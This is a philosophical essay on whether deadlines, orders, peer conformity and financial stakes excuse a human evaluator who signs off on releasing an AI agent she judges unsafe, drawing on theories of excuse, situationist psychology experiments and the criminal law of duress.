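# Whether Situational Pressure Excuses Engineers Who Deploy AI Systems They Judge Unsafe

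## What an excuse is, and the case in question

People who build and test AI systems sometimes judge a system unsafe but help release it under pressure. Whether the pressure excuses them is a question about moral responsibility, which concerns when people deserve praise or blame. Some philosophers hold that orders, deadlines and threatened losses can reduce or remove the blame for a wrong act. Others answer that such pressure only makes the moral standard harder to meet, and that people can be to blame for failing a hard standard. The dispute is much older than AI, and most of its standard examples involve tyrants, shopkeepers and people in a hurry.

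An invented case will help distinguish the possible answers. A safety evaluator at an AI company has been testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. She thinks there is a 5% chance that it will cause serious harm if the company releases it. On Friday her manager asks her to sign off on a Monday release. A sign-off is a named person's approval, and the company's rules forbid a release without it. Her colleagues have already signed. Her shares vest in two months, meaning they become hers if she still works there then. Nobody has threatened her, and she signs.

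Four verdicts on her are possible:

- She did no wrong. Perhaps the good that the agent will do outweighs a 5% risk, or perhaps delay would have hurt more people than release. A fact that makes an act permissible in this way is a justification, and it leaves nothing to excuse.
- She did wrong, and she is not to blame for it. She then has a full excuse.
- She did wrong and is to blame, though less than someone who signed with nobody leaning on her. This is mitigation, or a partial excuse.
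- She did wrong and is fully to blame. The pressure explains why she signed and changes nothing else.

Someone who pleads that "anyone would have signed" could mean any of the first three, so the plea settles little until she says which.

Most later writers take the distinction between the first verdict and the next two from J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone accused of doing something bad can accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad, which is a justification, or admit that it was bad but deny full or even partial responsibility, which is an excuse. In Austin's example, a man who has dropped the tea-tray might justify it by saying that an emotional storm was about to break out in the room, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp. The evaluator could say "the launch was on Monday" as either defence. She might mean that missing the date would have been worse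 than taking the risk, or that she had no time to think. Austin admitted that ordinary speakers blur the distinction and that some pleas, such as provocation, are borderline. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, finds that both defences exculpate and that philosophers have had trouble agreeing on what separates them.

Austin thought that few excuses clear a person completely and that the average one only lessens the blame. He also noticed that the same plea can work for a small wrong and fail for a grave one. Someone who treads on a snail can plead that he did it inadvertently, but someone who treads on a baby will be told that he ought to look where he puts his feet. The evaluator's hurry might excuse a spelling mistake in her test report. It is a weaker excuse for signing off, because the company requires a sign-off so that somebody will stop and look.

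An excuse can also fail because of what the person did earlier. *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow* (Isserow, 2024) gives the example of Linda, who puts on lipstick while driving and hits a child she has not seen. Her ignorance of the child resulted from her own choice, so she remains indirectly responsible. An evaluator would be in the same position if she had known the launch date for a month, kept putting off her hardest tests, and then pleaded on Friday that she had run out of time. Isserow also distinguishes excuses from exemptions, which cover people, such as young children, who lack the capacities that blame presupposes. The evaluator has those capacities, so she would not be exempt.

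### What she knew

Aristotle held in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people act involuntarily when they act under compulsion or through ignorance. Drawing on this pair, philosophers now usually hold that a person can be blamed only if she had enough control over what she did and in some sense knew what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents these two conditions as separately necessary and jointly sufficient, although some philosophers, according to its notes, treat knowledge as part of control.

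The encyclopedia divides the knowledge condition into awareness of the act, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives, though not every philosopher accepts all four. The evaluator has all four, or very nearly. She knows that she is approving a release, that it may hurt people and roughly how, and that she could decline.

She would be hard to excuse even on the theory most lenient toward wrongdoers. Its defenders, whom the encyclopedia calls volitionists, argue that a person who acts in ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance, which requires that it came from an earlier act she knew to be wrong. If she did not know that the earlier act was wrong, the same test applies to that ignorance. Blame therefore always depends on an act she did while consciously believing it wrong, all things considered. On this view very few people are to blame for anything,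 but someone who signs while thinking "I should not be doing this" is to blame.

The evaluator believes that the agent is unsafe, but she may not believe that signing is wrong all things considered. She may have told herself that her family's finances justify it. Gideon Rosen, a volitionist, counts even a person who thinks that self-interest sometimes outranks morality as ignorant in the relevant way. Most philosophers take this as a sign that the volitionist argument is flawed. Alexander Guerrero's alternative fits the evaluator better. He holds that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, because uncertainty about the harm one may do is itself a reason for restraint. Since the evaluator judges the agent unsafe, she cannot plead that she did not know the facts, and her remaining plea of ignorance is weak.

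How far ignorance could excuse the evaluator depends on what it means to judge a system unsafe. She might firmly believe that the agent will hurt people. If so, having poor grounds for that belief does not obviously excuse her. Rosen imagines a man, Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist and so did not know that the stuff was arsenic, yet he is as much to blame as if he had known.

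Or she might hold a probability, as she does here. At 5%, signing will probably do no serious harm, but it does not follow that signing is probably all right. *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* (Bruno 2022) retells Frank Jackson's example of a doctor choosing among three drugs. Drug A will relieve a patient's skin complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. Even if C is in fact the cure, most people think that she ought to prescribe A and that prescribing C would be recklessly wrong. If they are right, the evaluator's signature on Friday can be wrong whether or not any harm follows on Monday. Some philosophers disagree and hold that the facts, known or not, determine what a person ought to do. On either view, a probability alone does not amount to "unsafe", because it also matters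 whether the people at risk have accepted that risk. A patient may reasonably accept a 5% risk from an operation, but the people the agent might harm have not agreed to any risk.

Finally, "unsafe" might mean that the agent failed a test the company set in advance. The failure is on record whatever the evaluator believes, and she may honestly think the test was a bad one. If she signs for that reason, she breaks a rule without going against her own judgement, and the question of what pressure excuses hardly arises. Much the same holds if she takes her colleagues' signatures as evidence and lowers her estimate. This is deference, which means accepting another's judgement because it is more likely to be right. The hard case is the evaluator who signs while her estimate is still 5%.

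### Whether she had control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out one standard notion of control, on which a person controls what she does if she could have done otherwise. The evaluator could have done otherwise. Aristotle's example of outright compulsion is a man carried off by a whirlwind, and nothing forced the evaluator in that way on Friday.

Aristotle also considered harder cases, such as a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm, or a man ordered to do something disgraceful by a tyrant who holds his parents or children. He thought these acts were mixed, but closer to voluntary, since the person chooses them at the time. He held that people sometimes deserve pardon because no one could have withstood the pressure they were under, but that there are some acts a man should not do even to escape a painful death. The strength of the pressure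 and the seriousness of the act therefore both matter, and pressure that excuses a minor wrong may not excuse a major one.

Isserow's cases are closer to office life. In one, a woman is walking her dog when her boss calls, orders her to come in and threatens to fire her. She knows that the boss does not mean it, but the call sets off a mild panic attack, and she hurries away without cleaning up after the dog. Isserow thinks that she has at least a partial excuse, mainly because the panic, rather than the threat itself, weakened her ability to do what she meant to do. Isserow contrasts this with giving in to temptation, which may be understandable but is no excuse. Austin had drawn the same distinction with the example of a college dinner where there is one portion of ice cream for each guest. He takes two, but he does so calmly, without snatching or wolfing, so he has succumbed to temptation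 without losing control of himself.

Bruno reaches a similar result about stress. A kindergarten teacher, short of sleep and at the end of a bad morning, screams at a child who has thrown a toy at her. If she lost control and had no good reason to expect it, she may be blameless. If she decided to vent her anger, the stress only reduces her blame. Signing a release form looks much more like a decision than a loss of control. On these accounts, an evaluator who signed in a panic could claim mitigation, but one who thought about her shares and then signed could not, at least on grounds of lost self-control.

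Control can also mean what David Brink calls situational control, which is freedom from manipulation or coercion that would leave a person without any reasonable alternative. Even a perfectly calm person can lack it. As Warmke (2022) explains in *Responsibility and Situationism*, its absence excuses someone whose capacities are fully intact. The evaluator can decline, but much of the disagreement about her is over whether declining is a reasonable alternative, given the consequences for her.

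### Whether there is a list of excuses

So far, ignorance, compulsion and threats have been treated as removing blame while leaving the act wrong. Philosophers since Austin have often listed excuses on that assumption. Bruno argues that such a list is incoherent, because the items on it can also change what a person is permitted to do.

In his example, mobsters threaten to beat up a grocer, Dudley, unless he fires an employee and hires one of their relatives. If the only employee he can fire is Ralph, an excellent worker whose family depends on his wage, the traditional verdict is that Dudley does wrong in firing him but has an excuse. If Dudley can instead fire Ollie, a mediocre worker from a well-off family who does not deserve to lose his job either, doing so seems permissible. Firing either man would have been wrong without the threat, so the threat has made firing Ollie permissible,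 which is what a justification does.

A defender of the traditional view can use Bruno's arithmetic to reply that threats make some acts permissible and excuse others that remain wrong. Suppose Dudley's reason against firing Ralph has a weight of 40, his reason against firing Ollie has a weight of 20, and the threat gives him a reason to fire somebody with a weight of 30. Firing Ollie comes out 10 ahead, so it is permissible. Firing Ralph falls 10 short, so it is wrong. If duress also excuses any wrong that falls short by no more than 15, Dudley has a full excuse for firing Ralph. If the mobsters threatened the same beating to make Dudley kill Ralph, the killing would fall so far short that he could claim mitigation at most.

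Bruno thinks the drawbacks of this defense of full excuses are too great. It leaves room for them only in a narrow range of cases between permissible acts and culpable ones, and those cases can be explained in other ways. Perhaps Dudley is slightly to blame, but most people lack the standing to blame him because they would have done the same. Bruno's argument rests on intuitions about invented cases, and he does not present it as a proof. It also does not rule out excuses that only reduce blame, and he expects most real excuses to be of that kind.

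Even if the band exists, where the evaluator's act falls relative to it depends on how bad the "serious harm" would be and what she would really lose by declining. If the worst outcome is that some customers lose a day's work, the pressure might come close to justifying her. If the worst outcome is deaths, it is hard to see how a two-month wait for some shares could bring her near the band. A middle option would change things again, as Ollie did. If she could approve a small supervised trial instead, the pressure might make the trial permissible and weaken her case for approving the full release.

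### The kinds of pressure

Situational pressure is any feature of a person's circumstances that pushes her towards an act. For engineers, the usual pressures are orders, deadlines, the conduct of colleagues, money, fear of dismissal and competition between firms. These work differently, and there is no reason to expect them all to excuse in the same way.

An order puts authority behind an act but does not by itself remove the alternatives. Warmke, following Brink, denies that a request or instruction is coercion when no threat backs it. Fear of dismissal is closer to Dudley's situation, though losing a job is much less serious than being beaten, and the threats covered by the legal defence of duress are more serious still. A person can also fear dismissal when nobody has threatened it, as the evaluator may.

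Money is the weakest candidate for an excuse on the older accounts. Aristotle thought it absurd for people to blame the pleasant things outside them rather than their own readiness to yield. But the evaluator may see the shares as something she already has and could lose, and then her plea seems closer to the grocer's. It is debatable whether the two pleas should be treated alike, since the same shares can be described as either a temptation or a potential loss.

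Deadlines and silent colleagues can affect a person's attention before she begins to weigh consequences. Warmke recounts a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students across a campus, past a man slumped in an alleyway. Of those under little time pressure, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in the greatest hurry. In a 1969 study by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, 70% of people who were alone went to help a woman they heard fall in the next room, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Small pressures had large effects in these studies, but both concern people who failed to step in during a sudden emergency. The evaluator has to perform an act, on a matter she has studied, under a deadline she knows about. Warmke thinks such studies are unflattering to human beings but do not show that circumstances generally destroy their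 capacity to respond to reasons.

Outsiders may also miss this sort of pressure. Isserow cites evidence that people explain their own bad conduct by circumstances and other people's by something about the person. In a 2021 study, subjects who imagined having a car accident themselves were more willing to blame the driving conditions when these were poor. When they imagined someone else's accident, they blamed the driver whatever the conditions. Bertram Malle's 2006 review of earlier research had cast doubt on the pattern in general but found it for bad behaviour. People who judge the evaluator from outside are therefore likely to give too little weight to the pressure she faced on Friday, and she is likely to give it too much.

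Competition between firms affects the company first. The evaluator encounters it as an argument that if this agent is not released on Monday, a rival will release a worse one. She may accept this argument and still be calm, with every alternative open to her. If the argument is good, it gives her a reason to sign and supports the verdict that she did no wrong. If it is bad, she needs some other fact about her situation to excuse her.

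## The case that pressure excuses

The best-known recent argument that pressure excuses is about soldiers. In *From My Lai to Abu Ghraib* (2007), the philosophers John Doris and Dominic Murphy discuss two wartime atrocities. American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and American guards abused detainees at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison in 2003. Doris and Murphy hold that nothing justifies such acts, but that many of the people who commit them are not morally responsible, because their situation has damaged their ability to judge and act well.

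So they are offering an excuse, not a justification. Even if their argument excuses a massacre, it may not excuse a signature on a release form. The signature is a much smaller wrong, but the pressures on the evaluator were also much milder than those of a war, so the argument has to be examined step by step.

### Doris and Murphy's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for an act only if she was normatively competent when she did it.
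2. Some situations seriously impair normative competence.
3. People who commit atrocities in war are usually in situations of that kind.
4. So people who commit atrocities in war are usually not to blame.

Normative competence is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. In a talk published by University of Oxford Podcasts, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale says it includes the ability to make ethical judgements and the self-control to act by them, and that many philosophers think blame requires normative competence or something close to it. People who lack it altogether are exempt from blame, and Doris and Murphy apply the same condition to healthy adults who lose it temporarily. This seems fair, because if a lifelong inability to recognise or act on moral reasons removes blame, a temporary inability should also remove it while it lasts.

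The second premise rests on situationism, the view that people's circumstances shape their conduct far more than most people expect. Doris and Murphy, quoted in Warmke's *Responsibility and Situationism*, hold that situations "affect how circumstances are observed, interpreted, and evaluated". If they are right, a situation can distort a person's judgment before the person makes any choice. A frightened soldier may see a villager as an enemy. If he then attacks the villager, he doesn't know he is doing wrong, so the problem isn't that he failed to stop himself.

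Some of the experiments behind this premise involve very small pressures. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several others, secretly working for him, had given an obviously wrong answer. Brink reports in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity* that Asch's subjects answered wrongly 32% of the time and that 75% did so at least once. Of 35 people who faced no such group, only one ever gave a wrong answer. The evaluator was in a similar position on Friday, since all her colleagues had signed before her.

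Another experiment seems closer to Abu Ghraib. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned student volunteers to play guards or prisoners in a mock prison. He had planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days because the guards had become abusive. *Situationism, normative competence, and responsibility for wartime behavior* (Talbert, 2009) notes that journalists soon compared the two prisons. But Zimbardo's study only weakly supports the second premise. He had no comparison group of guards working under other conditions, so he could not show which features of the mock prison changed the students' behaviour, or whether those features damaged anyone's competence.

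The third premise is easiest to accept for soldiers under fire, who may be terrified, exhausted and grieving for friends. Doris and Murphy extend it much further, to soldiers whose judgement has been distorted by military culture and propaganda about the enemy. Brink accepts that the heat of battle can fully or partly excuse wrongdoing, but doubts that this excuse covers other kinds of wrongdoing in war.

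A defender who applies the argument to the evaluator needs a different third premise, that people who approve releases under deadline are usually in a situation that seriously impairs their competence. Nothing about My Lai supports this premise, but the effects of mild pressure in the laboratory studies might. If hearing strangers give a wrong answer can make a person misreport the length of a line, then a manager, a launch date and a row of signatures might well affect how an evaluator weighs a 5% risk.

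The experiments show that situations change what people do, but the argument holds only if situations reduce what people are able to do. When petrol prices rise, people drive less, but they are still able to drive. Defenders therefore need a way to tell whether pressure has impaired a person or only influenced her.

### Piovarchy's test for impaired capacity

Piovarchy (2022), in *Situationism, capacities and culpability*, proposes a test for whether a situational factor impeded people's capacity to respond to moral reasons. To apply it, one compares how people respond to those reasons with and without the factor, then lists the possible explanations of any difference. If the best explanation is that the factor made people less able to respond, they have some excuse.

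Researchers learn that alcohol impairs driving by comparing drivers who have been drinking with drivers who have not. Those who have been drinking miss more signals and brake more slowly. The researchers do not have to prove that a particular drunk driver could not have stopped in time. Their finding also holds even though many drunk drivers get home safely, because a reduced capacity is sometimes enough.

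Piovarchy criticises three other ways of deciding whether someone was able to avoid doing wrong. The evaluator's case brings out a difficulty with each.

Asking whether a reasonable person would have signed doesn't tell us whether this evaluator could have refused on Friday. If a reasonable person always does what she ought to do, she never signs when signing is wrong, so nobody who wrongly signs has an excuse. If she is just an average person, the answer depends on what most people do.

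Counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different, may not settle whether the evaluator was able to refuse. If she would have refused with a government inspector sitting in her office, that seems to show that she was able to. But the inspector's presence might have jolted her into paying attention and so restored an ability she lacked without him. Piovarchy also criticises the related idea that behaviour is excusable when others can understand it. Most people can understand why somebody would keep quiet for the sake of valuable shares, but it does not follow that she was unable to speak.

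The third method uses base rates, the proportion of people who do the wrong thing in a given situation. Most drivers break the speed limit on an empty motorway, though nearly all of them could slow down, so a wrong can be common and still easy to avoid. A particular person might also be unable to avoid a wrong that almost nobody commits. The plea that "anyone would have signed" appeals to a base rate, so on Piovarchy's view it fails as evidence that the evaluator lacked the capacity to refuse.

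His own test is more lenient toward the people in the psychology experiments, many of whom he regards as mostly excused. A study that Warmke describes shows why this is plausible. In 1975 Kenneth Mathews and Lance Canon had a man with his arm in a cast drop a stack of books while getting out of a car. With ordinary background noise, 80% of passers-by stopped to help, compared with 16% when a loud lawnmower was running nearby. Nobody paid the passers-by to ignore him, and there is no reason to think that kinder people happened to walk past when the lawnmower was off. Noise is also not much of a reason to leave an injured man to pick up his own books. The remaining explanation is that the noise made it harder for them to notice his need or respond to it.

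Even here the rival explanation can't be fully ruled out, because people may have hurried on to get away from the noise. It is stronger for the seminary students who passed a slumped man on their way to give a talk. Being late would have let down the people expecting them, so some may have made an ordinary decision about priorities.

The test also needs a baseline. Before it can show that a factor took a capacity away, someone has to decide which pattern of behavior shows people with their capacities intact. In a 1972 study by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, 16 of the 18 people who found a coin in a telephone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with only one of the 24 who did not find a coin. Despite this large difference, it would be strange to conclude that people who find no coin are impaired, since nearly everyone goes through an ordinary day without finding one.

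Piovarchy has not applied the excuse to every case. In *Situationism, subjunctive hypocrisy and standing to blame* (2023), he calls the obedient subjects of Stanley Milgram's experiments, most of whom gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when told to, blameworthy and says they could have refused without giving up much.

### The test applied to the evaluator

No one has run the experiment that would settle the evaluator's case, but it would have to look something like this hypothetical example. Suppose 100 evaluators each believe that an agent has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. Ten of them sign when there is no launch date, but 70 sign when the launch is on Monday.

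If the 10 would have signed anyway, the deadline accounts for the other 60 signatures. If we know only that an evaluator signed under the deadline, the chance that she would have signed without it is 10 in 70, or about 14%. So she probably signed because of the deadline. That explains her signature, but it excuses her only if the deadline worked by impairing her.

The deadline may have impaired the evaluators' judgment. Hurry can narrow attention, and an evaluator who is rushing to finish may stop thinking about the people the agent could hurt. But the deadline also gave evaluators more to lose by refusing to sign. An evaluator who refused when there was no launch date just went on testing, whereas refusing before a Monday launch would have annoyed her manager, spoiled her colleagues' plans and perhaps put her shares at risk. Sixty people may have signed to avoid these consequences, with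 their judgment unimpaired.

The figures of 10 and 70 fit both explanations equally well. Varying time pressure and the penalty for refusing independently could distinguish them. Suppose the company guaranteed some evaluators their jobs and shares whatever they decided, and gave others a month to decide but made it clear that it would penalize them for refusing.

| Conditions | Signatures if hurry impairs evaluators | Signatures if evaluators respond to cost |
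|---|---|---|
| No hurry, refusal costs nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Hurry, refusal is costly | 70 | 70 |
| Hurry, refusal costs nothing | about 70 | about 10 |
| No hurry, refusal is costly | about 10 | about 70 |

The result would probably fall in between. Suppose 30 evaluators signed in a hurry with nothing to lose. Assuming that neither pressure makes anyone less likely to sign, hurry alone would account for about 20 of the original 60 extra signatures, and the other 40 would depend on what the evaluators stood to lose by refusing. There would then be roughly a 2 in 7 chance that an evaluator who signed under both pressures would have signed because of hurry alone. That would be some ground for mitigation if nothing else were known about her.

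Even hurry alone might affect evaluators' decisions without impairing their thinking, so the direction of their mistakes matters. People too rushed to think clearly should make both kinds of mistake, approving some dangerous systems and rejecting some safe ones, while people protecting their jobs should make mostly the mistakes their manager would like. If the deadline raised wrongful approvals from 10 to 70 and left wrongful rejections unchanged, impairment would be a poor explanation.

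A third group could be warned beforehand about how deadlines affect people. Alfred Mele and Joshua Shepherd argue in *Situationism and Agency* (2013) that knowing about the influence of situations can help people resist it. If a warning reduced signatures from 70 to 30 while the shares and the launch date stayed the same, then what the evaluators stood to lose by refusing could not fully explain why they signed. This result would support the claim that the unwarned evaluators had been impaired, but it would also show that the impairment was fairly easy to prevent. Anyone who signed despite the warning would have a weaker excuse.

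Asch's experiment had the same ambiguity. His subjects might have come to doubt what they saw, or they might have seen correctly and not wanted to look foolish. When Asch let people write their answers privately, far fewer went along with the group. Much of the original effect therefore came from what people were willing to say in front of others. An evaluator who agrees with her colleagues in a meeting but would have voted the other way in a secret ballot is in the same position.

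The evaluator in the original case seems more like someone responding to what she would lose by refusing. She has studied the agent for weeks and still puts the risk at 5%, so the deadline has not stopped her from seeing the danger. Her shares and her manager's good opinion give her motives for signing that would explain her signature even if the deadline had no effect on her thinking. A defender could still claim that the pressure damaged her self-control, the other half of normative competence, so that she tried to refuse and could not. That does happen to people, but the claim needs evidence about her in particular, and the fact that 70 out of 100 evaluators signed does not provide it.

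### The law of duress

In criminal law, the defence of duress covers when pressure excuses. The most influential version in the United States is section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. A defendant has this defence if someone coerced her into committing the offence by using or threatening unlawful force against her or another person, and if "a person of reasonable firmness in [her] situation would have been unable to resist". The defence is unavailable if she recklessly put herself in a situation where such coercion was likely.

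According to Carolina Academic Press's *§ 23.08 Model Penal Code* (2022), the drafters' reason was that it is hypocritical for the law to impose a standard that judges are not prepared to affirm they should and could meet themselves. The case for excuse rests on a very similar moral thought, that people should not condemn someone for failing to do what they could not have done in her place.

The test of reasonable firmness does not depend on whether the defendant herself was able to resist. The drafters meant courts to consider plain facts about her, such as her age, size and health, but not her temperament. An unusually timid person who could not resist a mild threat would therefore be convicted. An unusually brave person who could have resisted a terrible threat, but chose not to, would have a defence if someone of ordinary firmness would have given in. Piovarchy's test could excuse the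 timid defendant and not the brave one, so a person may have a legal defence without a moral excuse, or the reverse.

The New Jersey case *State v. Toscano* (1977) closely resembles the evaluator's. The defendant, a chiropractor, had helped with an insurance fraud by supplying a false medical report. He testified that a man named William Leonardo had threatened him and his wife with violence. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Toscano*, the court adopted the Model Penal Code's approach and found that his testimony gave a factual basis for the defence. A jury had to decide whether a person of reasonable firmness would have gone to the police or been able to resist. Like the evaluator, he wrongly put his name to a document that other people would rely on. If her manager had threatened to have her husband beaten up, she could raise the same defence, if her signature was a crime. In most places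 it probably would not be, so the comparison mainly helps show what serious pressure looks like.

None of the pressures she faced, including the deadline and the possible loss of her shares, would qualify, because nobody had threatened her. Even if the manager had said "sign or you are fired", and firing her for refusing had been illegal, this would not have been a threat of force against a person.

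Some jurisdictions define duress even more narrowly. New York's statute (New York State Senate, *Section 40.00 Duress*) requires the use or imminent threat of unlawful physical force. A Massachusetts jury instruction, *Duress* (2017), describes a present and immediate threat that causes a well-founded fear of imminent death or serious injury, and it denies the defence to someone who had a reasonable opportunity to escape. An evaluator who could go home for the weekend and send an email on Sunday night would have had such an opportunity.

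There are good reasons for leaving out job loss. Almost everyone who commits a crime at work on a manager's orders has some reason to fear for her job. If that fear were enough, accountants who falsified the books and foremen who disabled the safety guards would have a defence for protecting their salaries by harming others. The law also expects people to accept losing a job rather than seriously hurt someone. A worker can find another job, sue her employer or claim unemployment benefits, though these may be little help to someone with rent due. The Model Penal Code deals separately, under justification, with a person who broke the law to prevent a greater evil.

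The exclusion for recklessness usually applies to someone who joins a criminal gang and later complains that the gang threatened him. It does not necessarily rule out the evaluator's excuse, even if she knew when she took the job that the company had pressured her predecessor to sign. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustifiable risk, and wanting to make the company's systems safer is a respectable reason for taking the job. Her excuse would be weaker if she had asked to be the person whose signature counted, knowing that she always gave way to this manager.

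### Whether moral excuses are wider than legal ones

The law of duress does not excuse the evaluator, but defenders of the excuse can answer that moral excuses may be broader than legal ones. A court has to decide whether to punish someone, using evidence that strangers can check. Anyone charged with fraud could claim to have panicked, and few juries could tell whether it was true. A generous legal defence may also encourage other people to give in to pressure. None of this shows that a person who really did panic was to blame. Her friends may know that she is telling the truth, and they don't have to decide whether to punish her.

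In *Does Situationism Excuse?*, Levy separates moral from criminal responsibility even further, arguing from situationism that a court can justly punish someone who is not morally responsible for what she did. Most legal theorists would reject this, since they think criminal responsibility requires moral responsibility. Defenders of the evaluator need only the weaker claim that a sensible legal rule can still treat some blameless people harshly.

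Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in the shooting of about 1,200 men and boys in 1995. He said he would have been killed if he had refused. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that duress is not a complete defence to killing innocent people, and convicted him. *Deviance, Aspiration, and the Stories We Tell* (Mohamed, 2015) discusses how badly criminal law fits ordinary people who commit atrocities at gunpoint. One can think the tribunal chose the right rule and still hesitate to say Erdemović was fully to blame.

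Legal rules on duress also differ from place to place, but the evaluator's moral responsibility presumably does not depend on whether she signed in Boston or Canberra. The common law does not allow duress as a defence to murder, but an Australian committee found no principled ground for that limit, and the federal government accepted its view. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Australia's federal code has also replaced the old test of ordinary firmness with a requirement that the defendant reasonably believed in the threat and responded to it reasonably. The code does not limit duress to threats of violence, so a threat of dismissal is not automatically excluded, although approving something dangerous would rarely be a reasonable response to it.

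The official commentary on Hawaii's duress statute suggests how a wider moral excuse might work. It bases the defence on the principle that the law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. Without the statute's limit to unlawful force, this principle would seem to excuse the evaluator, since 70 out of 100 people in her position signed. But Piovarchy rejects such appeals to base rates. A defender who follows him can drop the limit to force, but must require evidence of impaired capacity instead. This excuse would cover the evaluator who froze in front of her manager, even though no one had threatened her with force.

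Piovarchy argues in *Blame in the Aftermath of Excused Wrongdoing* that people who have an excuse can still acquire duties to improve themselves and to make reparation for the harm they did. This answers some people's objection that a wide excuse lets wrongdoers off too lightly. If the evaluator froze on Friday, she may not be to blame for signing. But by Saturday morning the panic has passed and the agent has not yet been released, so she can write to her manager and withdraw her signature. She would need a new excuse for failing to do so.

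## The case that pressure shows only how hard the standard is

The evaluator's defenders often begin by saying that hardly anyone in her place would have refused, and end by saying that she could not have refused. Being unable to refuse would clear her. But the fact that hardly anyone would have refused might show only that the company's standard is unrealistic, in the sense that people could meet it but mostly will not.

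The difference between being unwilling to do something and being unable to do it is easy to see when nothing moral is at stake. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, the philosopher David Estlund (2020) says he won't dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he easily could. Anyone could safely predict that he won't, but that prediction has no bearing on whether he is able to.

Most philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that people have no duty to do what they are unable to do. If the evaluator was truly unable to refuse, on this principle she had no duty to refuse and did no wrong that would need an excuse. Whether the principle applies to her depends on what counts as being unable.

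### What people cannot bring themselves to do

A common excuse falls between "would not" and "could not". An evaluator might go into a meeting meaning to say no, see her manager's face, and be unable to bring herself to do it. Estlund (2011) argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that being unable to bring oneself to do something does not in general cancel the duty to do it.

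Estlund was writing about political theories, which critics often dismiss for demanding more unselfishness than human beings have. His main example is a man called Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the roadside because that is easier than putting it out for collection. Bill is just deeply selfish, with no phobia, compulsion or illness. He wishes he had more willpower but cannot bring himself to stop. Estlund thinks it would be silly of Bill to claim that this inability frees him from the duty to stop.

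Nina stands behind Bill, and Kim stands behind Nina. Nina is selfish in the same way as Bill and wants to know whether she has a duty to stop. She and Kim each have the same case as Bill and get the same answer. The queue might contain every human being, but Estlund holds that its length doesn't strengthen anyone's case. If it did, and people turned out to be cruel by nature, nobody would have a duty not to be cruel. Likewise, if the first evaluator in a queue has no good reason for signing, she doesn't gain one because 69 others line up behind her.

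Estlund also offers a working definition of ability: a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. Anyone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but nobody has the ability to do it, since persistence makes no difference. By this definition, the evaluator was able to refuse to sign, because the form would have stayed blank if the evaluator had tried to leave it blank and had not given up.

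Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, objects that this definition counts people as able to do too much. He thinks a person can do something only if she would tend to succeed after repeated good-faith attempts. Suppose Danny starts writing a book and drops it as soon as the work becomes hard. He still counts as able to write one, because he never seriously tried. Claudia works hard at her book but eventually abandons it because she dreads what readers will say. By Wiens's definition, she is unable to write one. An evaluator who had earnestly tried to refuse at three earlier launches and lost her nerve each time would be like Claudia, so by the same definition she would have no duty to refuse at the fourth.

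In *Reply to Wiens*, Estlund (2015) answers with the example of Janna, who rightly believes that she must keep her investments out of apartheid South Africa. She can afford the losses, and for a long time she forgoes tens of thousands of dollars. Eventually she gives in and invests. She made a good-faith effort, so Wiens would have to say that she was unable to keep her money out and had no duty to do so. That is very hard to believe, and no easier to believe of an evaluator who could manage without her shares.

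Estlund accepts that fear can make people unable to act. He gives the example of a very tall ladder. Most people climb the first few rungs without hesitation, then come to rungs they would much rather not climb, and then to rungs they will not climb. Somewhere above that, they may be so frightened that they cannot think straight, or their muscles may seize up. They are then unable to go on, because trying harder would not help. An evaluator who hyperventilates when her manager hands her the form may have reached that point, but one who dreads an argument on Monday morning is still able to act and would just rather not.

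It may also matter whether the engineer could have changed. Southwood (2015), in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, imagines that Bill could never have broken his habit, however hard he tried. Southwood finds it far from obvious that this Bill still has a duty to stop. But he thinks such cases are extremely rare, since selfish people can change and some people overcome even phobias. He points out that social norms keep most of us from being able to bring ourselves to turn up naked at the office, but we could become less inhibited by spending time with naturists. Reluctance to say no to a manager in front of colleagues seems to be an inhibition of this kind. An engineer who has given way at the last two launches knows that she has it, and she can practise refusing or bring an ally.

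Estlund denies that justice demands less of people because their motives are limited, but he does not say the same about limits on their thinking. *Which Limitations Block Requirements?* raises another difficulty by arguing that no principled line separates the two kinds of limit. Under a deadline, for example, an evaluator may stop caring about the agent's users because she is no longer thinking about them. The objection has less force against someone who walks into the meeting with the 5% figure in mind.

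A company that knows most evaluators will sign under pressure may be foolish to let its safety depend on their signatures, but that does not mean the evaluators owe users any less. This parallels Estlund's example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but who will never write it if he accepts. Many philosophers think that he therefore ought not to accept. Estlund takes no side on that, but argues that even if they are right, the professor still ought to accept the review and write it.

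### From duty to blame

Moen (2022) complains in *How Do You Like Your Justice, Bent or Unbent?* that Estlund's dispute with his opponents is only about the meaning of the word "justice". A friend of the evaluator could similarly object that even if we call refusal her duty, as Estlund would, we still have to decide whether to blame her. The objection is fair. An excuse presupposes a broken duty, so an argument that she still has the duty under pressure cannot show that she has no excuse for breaking it.

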